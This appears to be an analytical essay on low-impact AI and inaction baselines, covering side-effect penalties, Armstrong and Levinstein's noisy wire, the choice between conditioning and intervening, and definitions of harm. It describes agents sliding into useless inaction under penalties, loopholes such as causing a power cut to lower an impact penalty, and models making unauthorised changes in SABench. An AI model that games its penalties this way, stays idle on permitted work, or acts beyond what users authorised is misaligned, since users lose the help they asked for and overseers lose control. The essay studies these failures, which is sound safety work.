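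| | Starts if left alone | Starts if forced rich | Chance that forcing changes the mixture | The null act beats forcing when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working choke, engine cold half the time | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | λ is 0 or more |
| Working choke, engine cold 95% of the time | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.14 | λ is above 0.36 |
| Broken choke, engine cold 70% of the time | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.40 | λ is above 0.4 |

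In the first row, leaving the choke alone gives better outcomes even without the penalty, and the penalty increases its advantage. In the other two rows, forcing the mixture gives the car a better chance, but an agent with a high enough λ still leaves the choke alone. An observer who saw only that the agent did nothing couldn't tell whether doing nothing gave better outcomes or the agent just had a high λ.

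Inaction baselines describe what would happen if the agent did nothing, rather than what the agent expects to happen. The forecast allows for the chance that the agent will interfere, so a designer who mistakenly used it as the baseline would penalise inaction too.

Finding a good λ is hard when small acts have large effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, almost anything the agent does will eventually change the weather. A large λ will make the agent do nothing, but a λ small enough to let it act may also let it do real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Ignoring small details doesn't solve it. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison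 if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Agents built on language models can end up doing nothing for much the same reason. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained such agents with penalties for forbidden actions, such as destructive computer commands. The penalties are for breaking rules, not for deviating from inaction, but an agent that does nothing still avoids them all. When there was a penalty but no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, a result Li and Shi call the inaction trap. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents trained with both a penalty and a reward committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the reward alone, and took about three times as many productive actions. Both groups rarely solved a task, succeeding about 10% and 12% of the time.

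A penalty for doing harm can also make an agent somewhat less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could grant favours that might harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

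A baseline that doesn't penalize inaction is a poor guide if inaction is harmful. The main example Lindner and colleagues give is an AI driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The stepwise baseline is especially bad here, since it compares each action with letting go of the controls at that moment. Measuring against inaction from the moment the agent took over doesn't help if it took over from a human driver at full speed.

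Krakovna and colleagues note that if a car on a winding road would crash by default, the agent also gets no penalty for smaller harms, such as spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have caused them anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues think experts could sometimes design a safe default policy by hand. They think this problem has to be solved before anyone can use these penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

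The stepwise formula contains no term for how good the baseline is. It therefore gives the null act a penalty of zero both when the undisturbed system is a working choke, which does well, and when it is a moving car with nobody steering, which does very badly.

Inaction can also be wrong when the agent has caused none of the danger. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built gridworlds around the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent uses the stepwise inaction baseline and random auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation, but the penalty counts only losses. In one gridworld, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest path to the agent's goal. The table gives the results from the end of training.

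| What the agent is trained on | Person rescued | Vats left whole |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Task reward, penalty and empathy term | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The agent without the penalty smashed the vat to get through, which rescued people by accident. With the penalty, the agent went around the vat and left the person inside.

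The empathy term is the average of Qᵢ(s*, a) − Qᵢ(s*, ∅), where s* is the situation with the agent in the other person's place. Because this term also compares each act with inaction, the null act still scores zero, but an act that helps somebody scores more than zero and can outweigh the damage. In the most complicated of the six gridworlds, the agent took a detour to free the person without also smashing an empty vat.

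### Newer baselines

Some recent proposals keep a baseline but no longer use plain inaction. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, designs a kind of insurance for AI agents that send emails, make payments or change databases. The null act has only a preliminary role: an action counts as having side effects if it changes certain external things, such as a ledger, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't easily undo the change. The price of such an action is then

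toll = risk(loss if the agent does a) − risk(loss if the agent does a₀),

where a₀ is a safe default that serves the same purpose with less commitment. For sending an email, the default is to save a draft, and for paying an invoice, to prepare the payment for approval. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, since an operator who could choose them afterwards would pick whichever made the toll smallest. The default has a toll of zero by construction, just as the null act has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline. But somebody has to write a sensible default for every kind of action. For a car, it might be to slow down and pull over.

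An AI's impact can also be measured against what the user has authorised, instead of against doing nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised, and any other change counts as collateral damage. This solves the omelette problem, since authorised changes are not penalised however large they are. In tests of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. On 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question before changing anything. In 38.8% of the runs on those tasks, the model made changes without asking.

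An agent that never changed anything would have a perfect record of avoiding collateral damage in this benchmark too. To avoid rewarding inaction, the researchers separately report whether the agent achieved the user's goal. An idle agent would pass only the 45 ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to achieve, giving it a success rate of 22%, compared with an average of 89.2% for the models.

A paper from November 2026 uses inaction to define catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from the expected value, by the designer's own lights, of the future in which nobody deploys the agent. They call this the baseline value, V₀ for short. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but knocking over a vase is harmful without being a catastrophe. So they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value V₁, which is roughly the value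 of a world whose history has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × V₁ + (1 − η) × V₀.

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already brought about, and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the agent. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the baseline value, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

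Marklund and colleagues distinguish their use of the inaction baseline from its use in work on side effects, where an AI is meant to stay close to it. They use it to compare values, as the computer's owner does when she decides between tampering and the cinema. They imagine a designer who is building a city in the computer game Minecraft and could deploy an AI to help. If the AI built a far better city than people would have built by themselves, the result would be far from the baseline. A low-impact agent would be penalized heavily for that distance, but by Marklund and colleagues' measure the AI would have done well.

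## Whether to condition on the AI's inaction or intervene to produce it

To work out what the world would be like if the AI did nothing, a designer who uses an inaction baseline can either condition on the AI's inaction, as an evidentialist would, or intervene to produce it, as a causalist would. The two methods give different answers when the AI tends to be idle for reasons that also affect the outcome.

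### The noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose to condition. They give the AI the usual kind of goal, a task reward minus a weighted penalty for impact, which they call R. They put an upper limit on the task reward but not on R, so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous impact. (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs, and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur.)

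In their baseline, nobody ever switches the AI on. To give this a nonzero probability, they imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The penalty R depends on how much the future given X differs from the future given not-X.

They can't compare the two futures world by world, because every possible world either contains the running AI or doesn't. Instead, they propose a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on the whole list. If V is one way for all these facts to turn out, then

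R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|,

where the maximum is over every possible V. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing something on the list. Another of their measures asks how much someone would learn about things people care about by finding out that the AI was on. Both measures are evidential, since they count whatever X is a sign of, whether or not X causes it.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein say that a causal or counterfactual supposition may be better if one cares about X's causal consequences and not its value as evidence. They use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

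The wire makes the choice between conditioning and intervening matter less. Suppose a company switches on its AI only when business is good. The AI being off would then be evidence of a recession, so conditioning on it would give a baseline with high unemployment. The gas doesn't respond to the economy, so a signal blocked by the gas is no evidence of a recession. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) requires the same kind of independence before counting an AI agent's use of a tool, such as running code, as an intervention. An earlier forum post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, applies the same idea to an AI that writes another AI's source code, which a random event on the wire may erase before it arrives.

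The wire doesn't remove all confounding, because other things can stop the signal. Suppose the gas blocks it one time in a million, and there is a one in 100,000 chance of a regional power cut that would also keep the AI off. If the AI is off, the probability that there was a power cut is about 91%. The baseline is therefore probably a world with a power cut, and the AI could reduce its penalty by causing one itself. If the gas blocked the signal one time in a hundred, the probability would fall to 0.1%. Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to be almost certain to start, but the more reliable the wire is, the larger the share of failures that have other causes. An intervention that blocks the signal leaves the chance of a power cut at one in 100,000, however reliable the wire is. A designer who prefers conditioning could get much the same result by using the narrower event that the gas blocks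 the signal.

Conditioning also requires the AI to reason from a prior probability distribution, because it can be certain of X once it is running. Its probabilities given not-X would then be undefined under the ratio formula. Everitt and colleagues similarly require an evidential agent's model of the world to give every action a positive probability, even if the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

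### Excusing the impact that people want

A low-impact AI that gives a winning stock tip would normally be penalized for making its owners rich. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by conditioning on success as well. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, they do so by luck one time in a thousand, so these worlds needn't be strange in other ways. The owners are equally rich in the worlds being compared, so their wealth adds nothing to the penalty. The AI would still be penalized for taking over the stock exchange to make its tip come true.

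A causalist can also use this method, by first intervening on the wire and then conditioning on the announcement. The method therefore gives no reason to prefer conditioning to the causal supposition in the footnote.

Armstrong and Levinstein also imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about what happens if the other is off, in which case the laser will miss and a correct coordinate has little impact. Both therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser deflects the asteroid. This works even if Alice is nearly certain that Bob is on. It fails if they are robots that can see each other, because each must then assume that the other is off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined in that case.

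### Why the forecast cannot be the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein can let P(X) be close to 1 because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is. They couldn't do so if they measured impact from the forecast, as a short calculation that isn't in their paper shows. Take an agent with one act, a, and the null act, ∅, and let c be its credence that it will do a. By the averaging identity,

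P(E) = c × P(E | a) + (1 − c) × P(E | ∅).

Subtracting this from P(E | a) gives

P(E | a) − P(E) = (1 − c) × [P(E | a) − P(E | ∅)].

So the distance of a from the forecast is only 1 − c times its distance from the null act, and the distance of the null act from the forecast is c times the distance between the two acts. Suppose an accident has probability 0.6 if the agent does a and 0.1 if it does nothing.

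| Credence in doing a | Forecast | Distance of a from the forecast | Distance of the null act from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.595 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The real difference between the two acts is 0.5 in every row. In the last row, the measured impact of a is a hundredth of this, and the penalty for doing nothing would be 99 times as large as the penalty for a. An agent could avoid almost all of the penalty for a dangerous act by becoming confident that it was going to perform that act.

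The result also holds for whole distributions if the designer uses a measure like Armstrong and Levinstein's, which takes the largest difference between two sets of probabilities. It is the same fact about averages that made Claim 1 false for the undecided driver. An evidentialist can avoid the problem without the do-operator by using P(E | ∅) as the baseline.

### Records of inaction

P(E | ∅) can still be the wrong baseline if whatever determines when to do nothing is less random than a gas. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, 200 of which are faulty. Faulty machines fail unless somebody repairs them, and healthy machines never fail. The operators repair 180 of the faulty machines, always successfully, and leave the other 20 and all the healthy machines alone.

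| | Faulty | Healthy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators repair it | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators leave it alone | 20 | 800 | 20 |

According to the factory's records, 20 of the 820 machines that the operators left alone failed, or about 2.4%. If everyone left all 1,000 machines alone, 200 would fail, or 20%. The fault is a confounder, like the illness in the doctor example.

Now suppose an AI that can't tell which machines are faulty takes over the maintenance, and that a repair costs £5 and a failure £100. If the AI relies on the records, it will expect to lose £2.44 by leaving a machine alone, so it won't repair any. But leaving them all alone will lose an average of £20 per machine, so it should repair them all.

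The records would also distort an impact penalty. Repairing a machine chosen at random lowers its chance of failing by 20 percentage points, but that leaves it only 2.4 points from the baseline in the records. If the AI leaves every machine alone and the designer compares the actual failure rate with the records, she will penalize the AI for 17.6 points of damage even though it did nothing.

The designer also has to decide which kind of inaction she means. If the AI is in charge and idle, 20% of the machines fail. If nobody ever switches the AI on, the operators carry on as before and only 20 of the 1,000 machines (2%) fail. Both figures come from interventions, the first on how the machines are treated and the second on the AI, like blocking the signal on Armstrong and Levinstein's wire. Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Kosoy (2021) whose baseline is an agent that always delegates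 to a human. In the factory, this baseline would also give a 2% failure rate.

A designer can correct the records if they show which machines were faulty. Otherwise she could choose some machines at random and leave them alone, and about a fifth of those would fail. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It uses randomised runs to estimate how intervening at a given kind of decision would change the final outcome, and suggests reporting the estimates to users as a "decision impact score".

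An AI may also learn the right figure by trying things itself. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an AI "grounded" if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate. They think it may be reasonable to assume this of an AI that learned by reinforcement in the same environment. There is less reason to assume it of an AI that has only studied the operators' records.

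### Whether low impact fits expected utility

Even with the right baseline, a low-impact agent may not be maximising expected utility. Suppose a lamp in an empty office has a 50% chance of being on if the AI does nothing. The AI can switch it on or off with certainty. Either act changes the probability of light by 0.5, so R is 0.5. But if the AI tosses a fair coin to decide which act to perform, the lamp again has a 50% chance of being on, and R is 0. An agent that wants R to be low therefore prefers the coin toss to either act. No fixed utilities for light and darkness can give this ranking, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two acts' expected utilities and can't exceed both.

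People sometimes have preferences of this form. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) discusses an example based on a problem Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Two patients have an equal claim to a hospital's only spare kidney, and many people would rather hold a lottery than simply give it to one of them.

These preferences are a problem for both CDT and EDT, since both theories average fixed utilities. In Jeffrey's version of EDT, the preferences violate the averaging axiom. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to switch the lamp on or off, then "I switch it on or I switch it off" leaves the probability of light at 0.5. An agent that judged propositions by R would rank this disjunction above both of its parts, but the axiom requires all three to rank equally.

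Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with goals about how often something happens. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that certain such goals can't be written as a fixed reward for each state and action. Suppose an agent should keep a lamp on half the time. If light earns more reward than darkness, the agent will leave the lamp on permanently, and if they earn the same, its reward will be the same however often the lamp is on. Zahavy and colleagues train agents for such goals by treating the problem as a game in which a second player keeps changing the rewards. With the lamp, that player would raise the reward for darkness whenever the light had been on too much.

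Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that R is not a utility function, because the AI calculates it using its own probabilities. They worry that an agent with such a goal will try to change it, and that R might change if the AI modified the part of itself that makes predictions. The AI's ignorance can also lower R. An AI that cooks an undecided voter's breakfast may swing a close election, but they don't want to count that as a high impact if the AI couldn't have predicted it. The article *low impact*, on the same problem, asks whether it would then be acceptable to release poison as long as one didn't know who would be hurt.

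One way to make low impact fit expected utility is to include more information in the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory so that agents can care about what could have happened as well as what did. They don't discuss AI, but a designer could use the same idea. She could let an outcome specify both whether the lamp is on and whether it would have been on if the AI had done nothing, and subtract 1 point from the AI's utility if the two differ. Switching the lamp on, switching it off and tossing a coin to decide then each lower expected utility by 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. The chance that forcing the choke changes the mixture is a measure of this kind.

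Alternatively, the designer can calculate the penalty in advance from a known model of the environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does this for attainable utility preservation. Let T(s, a) be the probability distribution over the next state if the agent does a in state s. The penalty estimates a distance between T(s, a) and T(s, ∅). If the designer knows T, each pair of a state and an act has a fixed penalty, which she can subtract from the task reward. The agent then maximises its expected total reward in the ordinary way. If it tosses a coin between the two lamp acts, it pays the average of their penalties. (The loophole reappears if the office has a button that sets the lamp at random, because pressing the button gives the same distribution as doing nothing.)

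An evidential agent can maximise a reward like this, so it can have low-impact preferences after all. Its decision rule needs no causal concepts in this design, but the designer needs them to make sure that T(s, ∅) describes the effects of doing nothing. If she estimates it from the factory's records, and her states don't include whether a machine is faulty, she will get 2.4% again.

### Default actions in definitions of side effects and harm

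Some recent definitions explicitly compare interventions. To decide which actions have side effects, Chen's insurance scheme compares do(a) with the null act or a "no-op" named in the contract. The eventual loss also depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the contract must fix a policy for its later actions. Chen does not claim that the resulting price is the only correct one, since a different default or later policy would change it. An insurer could estimate the losses with a simulator, a causal model or logs of past runs. The logs would need the same care as the factory's records.

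*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a system for investigating harm after a group of AI agents has caused it. Investigators would replay the recorded events with some of the agents suppressed and calculate

effect = P(harm) − P(harm | do(these agents are idle)).

When one agent is suppressed, the others can still respond. If either of two agents would have done the damage without the other, suppressing only one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0, but suppressing both prevents the harm, so together they have an effect of 1. *low impact* describes the same problem for low-impact AIs and credits Armstrong with noticing it. If two AIs each serve as the other's backup, each can conclude that its own work makes almost no difference. Interventions don't solve this, because the second AI would take over if somebody stopped the first. *HANSARD* therefore compares the effect of suppressing the whole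 group with the effect of suppressing each member individually.

Definitions of harm often use a default decision in the same way. Bellot and colleagues measure the harm of a decision by how much better off someone would have been under the default, counting any case in which she would have been worse off as zero. If the default is to leave the choke alone, then with the original numbers, forcing a rich mixture lowers the chance of starting the car from 0.9 to 0.5. It stops a car that would otherwise have started on 45% of occasions and starts one that would otherwise have failed on 5%, so the harm is 0.45, although the net loss is only 0.4. An experimenter who knew only the two success rates could conclude only that the harm was between 0.4 and 0.5. To measure this kind of harm exactly, she would also have to know how often the same car would have behaved differently under the other intervention.

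An act can be harmful by this standard even if it is the best one available. If the engine is cold 95% of the time, the driver should force the rich mixture, but on 4.5% of occasions this will prevent the car from starting when it otherwise would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the corresponding proportion of people the harm rate, and notes that it can be large even for an action with the better average result.

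With more than two options, this kind of comparison can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer a definition based on the expected utility of each intervention, which always gives a consistent ranking. A simple invented case shows how a circle can arise. Three types of patient are equally common, and a higher score is better:

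| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Type 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching everyone from A to B makes two-thirds of the patients worse off. So does switching them from B to C, or from C back to A. The average score is 2 for every treatment, so a doctor who maximises expected utility will be indifferent.

Fixing a default removes the circularity, because each treatment then has a single harm rate. Whichever treatment is the default comes out as the least harmful. If A is the default, the rates are 0 for A, one-third for C and two-thirds for B. If B is the default, they are 0 for B, one-third for A and two-thirds for C.
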